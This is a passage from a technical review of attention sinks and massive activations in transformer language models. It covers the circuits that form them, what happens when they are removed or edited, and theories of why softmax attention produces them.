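However, the claim that this one dimension "controls" massive activations is too strong. In the same experiment, the first token normally received an average of 89% of the attention in the next layer. That share stayed near 89% for every setting of the dimension down to about −2.5, a range that includes 0, which is an ordinary value for other tokens. It dropped only at about −7.5, to 46%. So something else in the first token's vector must sustain the sink when the triggering dimension has an ordinary value. Part of the 46% is unavoidable because early tokens have few other tokens to attend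 to. Uniform attention over a ten-token sentence would still give the first token 29% on average.

RMSNorm may help produce the unusual input. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 4B, where massive activations emerge in layer 7. Before that layer, RMSNorm gives the first token and the others outputs of similar length. In layer 7, the first token's output is much longer and is concentrated in the dimensions with the largest learned gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main cause of the massive activations and that the gains before it regulate their size. A large gain on one dimension could plausibly produce the single large input that Mao and colleagues observed, but neither group tested this in the other's models.

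The "single layer" in the title does not apply to every model. Sun and colleagues list two step-up layers for Qwen2.5 7B, and Owen and colleagues saw the values in Falcon 2 11B rise in several steps.

### Carrying the value and cancelling it

As the surveys showed, the middle blocks barely change a massive activation once it is in the residual stream. In Qwen3 4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector keeps a stable length through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks. Qwen3 has no special marker at the start of a text, so the model must turn different first words into vectors with nearly the same direction.

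The late layers that cancel the value, called step-down layers, mirror the step-up layer. In Llama 2 7B, only the step-up and step-down layers have unusually large quadratic forms, and in both, SiLU acts nearly as the identity at the affected tokens. The late block can cancel the value reliably because it receives almost the same normalized vector every time and so produces almost the same output. For example, if a token arrives with 2,600 in one dimension, the block only needs to have learned to add about −2,600 when it receives that vector.

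### How normalization turns the value into a sink

Attention reads a normalized copy of the vector, and two giant entries shrink the rest of that copy much as one does. Suppose the first token's vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,000, one is 1,500 and the rest are near 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}000^2 + 1{,}500^2 + 4{,}094}{4{,}096}} \approx 39.1.$$

With the gain at 1, normalization brings the two large entries to about 51 and 38 and the others to about 0.03. A period in the middle of the text might have the same two large entries but unrelated values near 1 or −1 everywhere else. The cosine similarity between the two vectors would then be above 0.999, compared with about 0 if the large entries were removed. The differences between the two tokens are still in the residual stream, but after normalization they make up very little of the attention block's input.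 Sun and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2 7B, where the affected tokens' vectors differ before the step-up layer and point in almost the same direction after it.

The exact size of the large entries hardly affects the normalized vector. If they were 20,000 and 15,000 instead, they would still normalize to about 51 and 38. Only their ratio matters, and the step-up layer keeps it nearly constant.

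A head's key is a linear function of this normalized vector. If the large entries are in dimensions $a$ and $b$, the key at the first token is approximately

$$k_1 \approx 51\,W_K e_a + 38\,W_K e_b,$$

where $W_K e_a$ and $W_K e_b$ are the two columns of the key matrix that belong to those dimensions. The key is therefore almost the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two of the many dimensions available to a head. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues measured the first token's normalized vector in layer 3, right after the step-up layer. Dimension 2533 had a magnitude of 1.26 and the average was 0.0048, a ratio of about 260. Since no entry can exceed 64 before the gain, a magnitude of 1.26 implies a gain of only about 0.02 for this dimension. Even so, it dominates the vector.

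A fixed key does not make a sink by itself. The queries of ordinary tokens must also match it better than they match each other's keys. Suppose a query scores 2 with the first token's key and −3 with each of 50 other keys. The first token then receives

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 50\,e^{-3}} \approx 75\%$$

of the attention. Because the key hardly changes, training can adjust the head's query matrix to produce such a gap for nearly any text. Li and colleagues compared the first token's key in each head of layer 3 with the direction to which that head's query matrix responds most strongly. In heads where the two aligned well, the score was positive for nearly 100% of tokens. Sun and colleagues describe a similar difference between heads: in those with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys, and in the others they do not. Their evidence for this comes from two-dimensional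 plots of one head of each kind, which can distort distances.

Sinks can form before massive activations, even in trained models. When Kiya and colleagues moved the beginning-of-text marker to 16th place in Mistral 7B, a sink formed on it before the massive activations emerged in layer 2. Shi and colleagues observed a sink in layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They suggest that the first token's direction is already rigid by then and that the block only amplifies it. The chain is thus one effective way for a model to produce a sink, but models retrained with other normalization can have sinks without any massive activations.

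### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 identifies the first position differently, using a learned vector $p_j$ for each position $j$ that marks the first token before the first layer. Unlike Llama and Mistral models, it also adds a learned offset, or bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the 124-million-parameter model to the position vectors, the query bias, the first feed-forward block and the key matrices.

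With a query bias $b_Q$ and a key bias $b_K$, the score between tokens $t$ and $j$ before scaling is

$$(W_Q x_t + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K).$$

One of the four terms in this product, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, depends only on the token that receives attention, so it shifts that token's score by the same amount for every query. In most of the model's deeper layers, this term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

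The reason is that when the first feed-forward block $F$ processes the position vector $p_1$, the sum $p_1 + F(p_1)$ has extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. These are also the dimensions to which the query bias responds most strongly through the key matrix. The calculation leaves out the first layer's attention and normalization, but it is a reasonable approximation, since at position 1 the sum has a median cosine similarity of 0.76 with the positional signal that the full first layer produces.

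The researchers tested the circuit on 300 passages of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to first position | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
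| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap their raw position signals at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Disconnect the keys from the three extreme dimensions | 0.367 | 65.2% |
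| Disconnect the keys from three random dimensions | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Swapping the processed position signals removes the sink entirely, judged against the 0.034 or so that the first position would get if attention were uniform. The identity of the first word makes almost no difference. The raw position vector doesn't matter either once the first feed-forward block has processed it, because later layers respond to the processed version.

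Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete. Nearly half the sink remains without query biases, and about two thirds remains when the keys no longer receive the three extreme dimensions, so other parts of the model must contribute.

Each identified part is also unnecessary for sinks in some other architecture. Llama models have strong sinks without a query bias. Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without any position encoding, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite work by Hong and Lee (2025) in which sinks occur without feed-forward blocks. They did not retrain GPT-2 without these parts, so the argument relies on comparisons between quite different models.

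In both GPT-2 and Llama, an early feed-forward block writes extreme values into a few dimensions at the first token, and later keys depend on them. The models differ in what marks the first token and in how queries match its key. In GPT-2, a learned vector marks the first position. In Llama, the causal mask does this by letting the first token attend only to itself. GPT-2's queries match the key partly through a constant bias. Llama has no such bias, so a head has to get the same effect from its query matrix. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a feature that is constant across tokens could replace the bias.

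An explanation of the sink in one model may therefore be wrong about which components form the sink in another. Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that removing one part of the circuit before training may not prevent sinks, because the model may learn to form an equivalent sink with the remaining parts.

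## Removing or editing the structures in trained models

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. This cache grows with the text. Window attention saves memory by keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, but it fails badly. That failure led to the first deliberate experiments on attention sinks.

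### Deleting the first tokens from memory

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the last 1,020. They named the first tokens "attention sinks". MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* traces the name to graph theory, where a sink is a node with links leading in and none leading out.

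The meaning of the first four tokens hardly matters, because perplexity was still only 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks. The loss of old text isn't the problem either, because a slower method works well without the original opening. In this method, the model processes the most recent tokens as if they were a new text each time it predicts a token. This probably works because the oldest token in the window now attends only to itself and becomes a new sink. Under window attention, the stored keys date from when the real first token was still there, and none of them can take its place.

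The damage is so large because the softmax makes attention weights add up to one. In the earlier example, a query gives 75% of its attention to the first token and shares 25% among 50 others. If the first token disappears, each of the other weights becomes about four times as large. The first token's value vector is usually small, so most heads at the same time go from contributing little to adding a strong mixture of irrelevant values.

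The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books. The total cache size is 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

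Xiao and colleagues conclude that models generally use several first tokens as sinks because their training texts had no consistent opening token. In their results, though, only Llama 2 7B gains much from keeping a second, third or fourth token. Removing the first tokens also harms some models far more than others. Falcon-7B may lose less because it also has massive activations on ordinary words, and some of those words could remain in the window as sinks, but nobody has tested this.

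StreamingLLM permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache and numbers positions by their place in the cache, so the distances between tokens never exceed those the model was trained on. Perplexity stays stable over 4 million tokens, and the method is up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window of recent tokens. The model still can't use text that has been deleted from the cache.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

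A massive activation could matter because of its constant size or because of what its variations reveal about the text. If $a(x)$ is its value on text $x$, it splits into an average and a deviation:

$$a(x) = \bar{a} + \delta(x).$$

Setting the activation to zero removes both its average $\bar{a}$ and its deviation $\delta(x)$. Setting it to $\bar{a}$ removes only $\delta(x)$, the only part that can carry information about the text. Sun and colleagues (2024) ran both tests, and Llama 2 13B behaves the same way as Llama 2 7B, whose results are given at the start. When the massive activations of the 13B model are set to zero, its perplexity rises from 4.88 to 5,729 and its mean accuracy falls from 71.94% to 37.50%. When they are set to their averages, perplexity stays at 4.88 and mean accuracy is 71.92%.

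The zero test is misleading by itself. The largest activation in Llama 2 13B averages about −1,278 with a standard deviation of 14.6, so zero is almost 90 standard deviations from the mean and far outside the range that later layers normally receive. The control experiment zeroed activations of ordinary size, for which zero is a common value. We should therefore expect some difference in damage whatever the massive activations do.

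*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a similar problem with ablations of ordinary units. In most of its models, average activations are close to zero, and setting units to zero or to an average gives nearly the same ranking of effects (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero, the correlation is only 0.541.

Because the average works as well as the real value, the later layers must be using the massive activation as a constant, like the fixed offset $b$ in $Wx + b$. Sun and colleagues found the same constancy in what attention does with it. They split a head's output at token $t$ into the part from the set $C$ of tokens with massive activations and the part from all others:

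$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} A_{t,j}\,v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} A_{t,j}\,v_j.$$

For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in Llama 2 7B, $C$ contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum, which is the vector these tokens add, is nearly identical at every later token and similar across texts.

The test preserves the location of each massive activation, so the model could still use that location even if the activation's size carries no information. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers put the averages on the tokens that already had massive activations. One of these tokens is the first period or line break, whose position depends on the text.

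Image models gave similar results. Some have extra learned tokens called registers. The researchers who introduced registers thought they might collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. In models of four sizes, this changed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the registers did collect information about each image, that information contributed little to accuracy on this task.

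### Clamping three dimensions in three models

Neither test measures whether the sink itself depends on massive activations. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) set the three dimensions with the largest activations to zero or to their median for all tokens after every layer, and measured the average attention to the first token.

| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Llama 3 8B |
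|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped dimensions | 138, 378, 447 | 130, 357, 966 | 788, 1384, 4062 |
| Attention to first token, before | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
| Attention to first token, after | 0.550 | 0.713 | 0.049 |
| Loss, before | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Loss, after | 8.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random dimensions instead raised the loss by at most 0.18, so all three models depend heavily on the dimensions originally clamped. But only Llama loses its sink without them. Li concludes that models with RMSNorm and fully rotated queries and keys produce the sink through a few dimensions, while models with LayerNorm produce it elsewhere.

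That conclusion is based on eight text sequences and one model of the first type. Llama 3 8B also differs from the other two in size, training data and feed-forward design, any of which could have affected the results.

Clamping seems to damage Llama much more broadly than Li's description of the effect as surgical suggests. Li calls it surgical because attention to the current and previous tokens barely changes, but those shares were already close to what uniform attention would give. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, rises from 1.37 to 3.84. Perfectly even attention on texts of 128 tokens has an average entropy of about 3.88 and gives the first token a share of 0.042, so clamped Llama's attention is almost uniform. The clamped model's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by assigning equal probability to every token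 in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000.

The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with the circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced. When they disconnected the keys from the same three dimensions, attention to the first position fell to 65% of normal. The results likely differ because clamping also changes the normalization, while editing only the keys does not. Once the giant entries are gone, LayerNorm no longer shrinks the rest of the vector, and other traces of the first position become stronger in the keys. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also used different texts.

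### Editing the hidden-state spectrum

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tried a much gentler change. They took the grid of residual-stream vectors after a layer, one row per token, and subtracted the average row. A singular value decomposition then expresses the remaining differences between tokens as a set of perpendicular patterns, each with a strength $\sigma_j$. The edit changes only the 32 largest strengths:

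$$\log \sigma'_j = \log \sigma_j + \eta\, d_j.$$

The numbers $d_j$ form a direction learned from other prompts, and $\eta$ sets the size of the edit. A final rescaling preserves the total variation. The edit comes after the layer has computed its own attention, so it can affect only later layers.

The researchers measured the difference between moving along the learned direction and moving against it, then compared this with the same difference for equal-sized edits in random directions. In Qwen2.5, an edit of 5% of the grid's total length lowered the score for later sink strength by 0.008. In GLM-Z1, a 2.5% edit lowered it by 0.015. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, a 2.5% edit raised it by 0.056, and the change was positive in all 30 test prompts. All three results differ from those of the random edits at the 5% significance level, though not by much. For gpt-oss, the middle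 95% of random-edit results ranged from −0.055 to +0.055.

The opposite signs contradict each other less than they seem to, because Yang and Song learned the directions differently. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the direction points towards prompts whose sink is about to form, but moving that way surprisingly weakens the sink. In gpt-oss, it points towards prompts with strong later sinks, and moving that way strengthens them, as expected. The architecture also differs. MIT Han Lab explains that gpt-oss has a trained number in each head's softmax that lets the head attend to no token, and some of its layers can't see the first token once it is far enough back.

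In Qwen2.5, the effect continued into the next layer, where average attention to the first token fell by 0.021, with decreases in 48 of 50 prompts. Queries also matched the first token's key less closely, but the length of that token's value vector showed no comparable pattern.

Their observations of unedited models also bear on whether massive activations come before sinks. In Qwen3, 40 of 50 prompts had a sink in layer 8, just after an extreme activation appeared in layer 7. The other 10 already had a sink in layer 4, which an extreme activation in layer 7 can't have started. Li found that massive activations never came later than the sink in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but the Qwen3 results show that this order is not general.

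### Do large activations make a model robust?

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different function. A neuron with weights $w$ and offset $b$ switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The distance from an input $x$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

For a neuron with weights $(0.1, 1)$ and no offset, the input $(2, 1)$ lies about 1.2 from the boundary where the neuron switches, and $(2{,}000, 1)$ lies about 200 from it. One huge entry can therefore keep small disturbances from switching the neuron.

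To test this, the researchers zeroed the largest activations in an image model, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia-160M. They then measured accuracy and how often predictions stayed the same after a small disturbance designed to change them.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% |
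| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% |
| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% |

In the two language models, the large values occur at every token, so they are closer to outlier dimensions than to massive activations as defined here. Removing outlier dimensions was already known to damage models, and a badly damaged model may change its predictions more easily for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. Replacing the large values with their averages would have helped to separate the effect of the mechanism from that of general damage, but the experiment only set them to zero.

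The formal argument also omits normalization. In a language model, a neuron's input vector is normalized, which limits how large any entry can be. A very large entry before normalization could still protect the model from disturbances in the other dimensions, because normalization shrinks them along with the rest of the vector, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Switching off heads

Because a head that attends almost only to the sink adds very little to the residual stream, removing it should do little harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They scored heads in 12 ways, set the outputs of those that looked least active to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. For six of the models, the table gives the largest share of heads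 they could zero while staying within 1% of the original accuracy.

| Model | Chosen by attention to first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.61% | 12.18% |

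A strong attention sink is weak evidence that a head is idle. Gu and colleagues found that 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B pass the usual sink threshold, yet in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 9% of heads could be identified as removable from their attention to the first token. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the first token still gives 60% to other tokens, and a head that is idle on most tokens may be essential on a few.

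The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer. It ranked among the top three in 13 of the 14 models. The score based on attention to the first token did worst in the OLMo 2 models, partly because they have few heads with strong sinks. On MMLU prompts, only 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct give the first token more than about 8% of their attention.

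The average of 12% is somewhat inflated because it uses the score, out of 11, that did best for each model on the same test. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also select heads separately for each input, so an engineer could not expect the same result from permanently deleting 12% of the heads. Permanent removal may still work for some heads. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) cites work by Sok and colleagues (2026) in which removing heads with high sink scores had a negligible effect on MMLU accuracy in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

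*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the sink token can remain important to the whole model even when some of the heads that specialize in it are expendable. This fits how attention is computed. Zeroing an idle head changes little because its output is already near zero, while deleting the sink token forces every idle head to mix in values from other tokens.

### Dependence after training

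If removing a structure makes a trained model collapse, that is weak evidence that a model built differently would need the structure, because the remaining weights were trained with it present. For example, a head's query matrix has learned to match a particular key at the first token and can't adjust when that key disappears.

Further training can reduce at least some of a model's dependence on these structures, as it did when researchers fine-tuned BERT without its outlier dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that their method for reducing the influence of sinks in trained Qwen3 models improves performance with or without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models using the method also scored higher than models using gated attention, in which a learned factor scales each head's output. That comparison may be unfair to gated attention, which its designers meant for use from the start of training.

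Removing part of a model is easier to interpret when performance does not drop than when it does. If a model keeps its accuracy on a task without an attention head, the head was not necessary for that task.

The average-value test also shows that a replacement for massive activations would have to supply a constant. The constant need not have a particular size. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two models with different learning rates that reached nearly the same perplexity, 10.1 and 10.2, with largest activations of 3,818 and 2,723. A designer could provide the constant directly as a trained parameter. Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way, and it had no massive activations and performed as well as a standard GPT-2.

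## Theory: why softmax attention would produce a sink

Ablations show that trained models depend on their sinks, but they don't explain why training produces them. One theory is that a sink lets a head do nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Another is that it keeps the representations of different tokens from blending. Two other theories are that the sink marks groups of tokens and that it serves as a fixed reference point for all tokens.

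### The no-op argument

Many attention heads are useful only in certain contexts, and in other contexts they do best to add nothing to the residual stream. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing, but it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This makes the head almost a no-op, the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) traces the view that sinks switch heads off to work by Bondarenko and colleagues (2023), among others.

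Suppose a text contains 999 ordinary tokens whose keys all have a score of 0 with the current query, and a sink with a score of 10. The sink's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}025} \approx 95.7\%.$$

The ordinary tokens share the remaining 4.3%. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output shrinks to 4.3% of what it would be without the sink. The head can still respond when an ordinary token becomes relevant. If that token's score rises to 15, it gets 99.3% of the attention.

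At a given score, the sink gets a smaller share of the attention in a longer text. With 99,999 ordinary tokens, a score of 10 would give the sink only 18% of the attention, and it would need a score of about 14.6 to get back to 95.7%. This may be one reason the sink ratio tends to fall as texts get longer.

An attention score is the product of the lengths of the query and the key and the cosine of the angle between them. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are unusually short, like its values, so the high scores that make it a sink come from the angle.

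Some heads behave as the argument predicts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. In the plotted example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

A head can also get a small output without a sink by spreading its attention evenly, if the value vectors of different tokens are independent and average to zero. The average of 999 such vectors is typically about 3% as long as a single one. This works badly near the start of a text, where there are few tokens to average, or if the values have a large component in common. A proof that heads need sinks has to rule out this alternative, and the sum-to-one constraint alone does not rule it out.

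### A necessity proof for one task

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives such a proof for a synthetic task. The task imitates heads that, like the apostrophe head, are active only after a certain trigger.

Each token is a vector of at least five numbers. The first three label it as the beginning-of-text marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest are its content, which is zero for the marker and random for all other tokens. Each text starts with the marker and has one trigger at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the marker, including the trigger itself. At every other position, it must output zero. For example, if the text consists of the marker, one ordinary token and the trigger, the target at the trigger is

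$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0,0,1,\,0.4,-0.2) + (0,1,0,\,0.8,\,0.6)\big] = (0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.6,\,0.2).$$

The theorem for one layer concerns a single softmax head with no residual connection, normalization or feed-forward block. Let $\eta$ be the model's largest error at any position in any possible text. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a small enough $\eta$ that the head must give the marker at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention at every non-trigger position, in at least a share $1-\delta$ of texts. The content must come from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The proof runs roughly as follows:

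1. The marker can attend only to itself, and the target there is zero, so its value vector can be no longer than $\eta$.
2. If the second token $x$ is ordinary, the target there is also zero. With $\alpha$ for the attention that $x$ gives itself and $Vx$ for its value vector, this requires $\alpha\,\lVert Vx \rVert \le 2\eta$. The head must therefore either ignore $x$ or give it a tiny value vector.
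3. A tiny value vector won't do, because a later trigger has to include $x$ in its average. Suppose two ordinary tokens differ in one content number and both have value vectors near zero. The correct average differs between them, but a head at the trigger can hardly tell them apart. It can only change how much of the trigger's own value it outputs, and some differences in content do not lie in that direction.
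4. The head must therefore ignore $x$, which leaves only the marker. Extra tokens can only reduce the attention that any existing token gets, so a similar limit holds later in the text.

For example, if $\eta$ is 0.01 and $Vx$ has a length of 0.5, then $\alpha$ is at most 4% and the marker gets at least 96%. Averaging cannot replace the sink in this task, because the output must be near zero in every text, even after a single ordinary token.

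The proof uses only two properties of softmax: the weights add up to at least some positive constant, and an extra token never raises the weight of an existing one. Ran-Milo shows that attention without the first property needs no sink. The example is ReLU attention, which replaces the exponential and the normalization with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the construction, the score between tokens $i$ and $k$ is 1 if $i$ is the trigger and $k$ is any token other than the marker, and 0 otherwise. The head divides the scores by the number of tokens since the marker, so a trigger at position 5 gives a weight of ¼ to each of tokens 2 to 5. Every other token gives a weight of zero to everything. The head solves the task exactly and never attends to the marker.

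The result for several layers is much weaker. In a stack of such heads, at least one ordinary position must attend strongly to the sink in at least one layer. The proof uses only the second token and multiplies its attention weights on itself across layers. If the sink never receives more than 90% of this token's attention, each weight is at least 0.1, and the product over $D$ layers is at least $0.1^D$. The proof works only if the error is much smaller than $0.1^D$, which is 0.0001 for 4 layers and $10^{-32}$ for 32. At 32 layers, the depth of Llama 2 7B, the theorem therefore covers only errors far smaller than training could achieve.

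Ran-Milo also trained models on texts of 16 tokens. A single softmax head gave the marker almost all its attention at every non-trigger position, while a single ReLU head gave it almost none. In a softmax model with residual connections, two layers and two heads per layer, every head developed a sink. With four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink. ReLU models of both sizes had no sinks.

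### How far the proof reaches

The one-layer theorem does not extend to a block with two heads, because two heads can solve the task without a sink at any ordinary position. Suppose head A always outputs the average of the tokens after the marker, while head B outputs the same average with the opposite sign at ordinary positions and attends to the marker at the trigger. The two outputs cancel at every ordinary position, and at the trigger only head A's average remains. Ran-Milo's two-head models developed sinks anyway, so training may reach the sink solution more easily than the cancelling one.

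The target of exactly zero is also stricter than a language model requires. A real head only has to add a vector that is small compared with the rest of the residual stream, or a constant one that later weights can account for. Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that sink tokens in Llama 2 7B do add a nearly constant vector.

The theorem is most relevant to heads that work alone and must output almost nothing by default. Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to the marker in these heads while keeping softmax may damage this off state or lead the model to form an equivalent sink elsewhere. The number of such heads in a large model is unknown and can't be derived from the theorem.

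### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit a different problem, which they call "over-mixing". Every attention block adds a mixture of earlier tokens to each token, and after many layers the tokens may become too similar to tell apart. For example, if two tokens have values of 0 and 1, and the later token moves halfway towards the earlier one in each layer, the difference between them is only about 0.001 after 10 layers. In transformers without residual connections or nonlinear steps, differences between tokens are known to shrink exponentially with depth. Real models have both, but Barbero and colleagues argue that great depth and long texts still cause over-mixing.

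They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $v$ is a token's vector and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. A path goes from $i$ to $j$ and visits one token per layer. Each step has a factor $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$, which is the attention between the step's two tokens, summed over heads. If the path stays at the same token, the factor also includes a constant for the residual connection.

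If a sink takes 90% of the attention in every head, each step between two different ordinary tokens carries a tenth of the weight it would have without the sink, and a route with three such steps carries a thousandth. The first token is the ideal place for a sink because changes to later tokens can't reach it, so it can't pass them on.

An upper bound does not show how large the actual effect is. The derivation also omits normalization and ignores how changing a token changes the attention weights. The account therefore depends on its experimental tests.

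Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and gave both versions to Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the model without the beginning-of-text marker than with it. The account predicts this, but the test used only one pair of texts. Removing the marker also removes Gemma 7B's massive activations, and losing them could damage the model in other ways.

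The account also predicts that larger models will have stronger sinks. The researchers counted heads that give the marker more than 80% of their attention on average, whereas the usual threshold is 30%.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The trend fits, but the no-op argument can also explain it. A model with 16 times as many heads may have more specialized heads, which would be idle more of the time.

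In the most informative test, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed strong ones. All reached similar validation losses.

The last set of models, trained on 30 billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens, differed in the role of the marker. In some, a document mask prevented tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same text.

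| Training | Test input | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed marker | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Marker always first | Marker and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document mask, no marker | Text only | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document mask, marker always first | Marker and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |

Barbero and colleagues conclude that a sink forms at the first position whether or not the marker is there. The table also shows that a strong sink isn't necessary for a low loss, at least at this size. Among models tested on the kind of input they were trained on, the sink ratio varies from 28% to 91% while the loss stays between 2.67 and 2.70. A model that always had the marker in training has a loss of 7.56 without it, so the Gemma experiment probably compared a working model with a damaged one.

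### Sinks as tags

Both accounts so far treat a sink as a token whose value vector contributes little. Zhang and colleagues propose that some sinks instead have value vectors that mark other tokens. In their account, a sink "catches" the attention of the tokens after it, "tags" them by adding the same vector to each, and "releases" them into the residual stream, where later layers use the tag to identify them as a group.

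They show that this could work with a small model that averages the numbers after a separator. A number $x$ becomes the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator becomes $(0, -s)$ with a large $s$. Suppose the text is 0.4, 0.7, separator, 0.2, 0.6, and $s$ is 20. In the first layer, the numbers after the separator have a score of 20 with it and less than 2 with everything else, so they attend almost only to the separator. Its value vector is $(0, 20)$, which the layer adds to each of them:

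| Token | Before | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, −1) | (0.4, 0) |
| 0.7 | (0.7, −1) | (0.7, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −20) | (0, 0) |
| 0.2 | (0.2, −1) | (0.2, 19) |
| 0.6 | (0.6, −1) | (0.6, 19) |

The second layer attends equally to all tokens with a large second number and returns their average, 0.4. Zhang and colleagues say the task makes this mechanism necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient. Their theorem establishes that particular weights solve the task, without ruling out other solutions.

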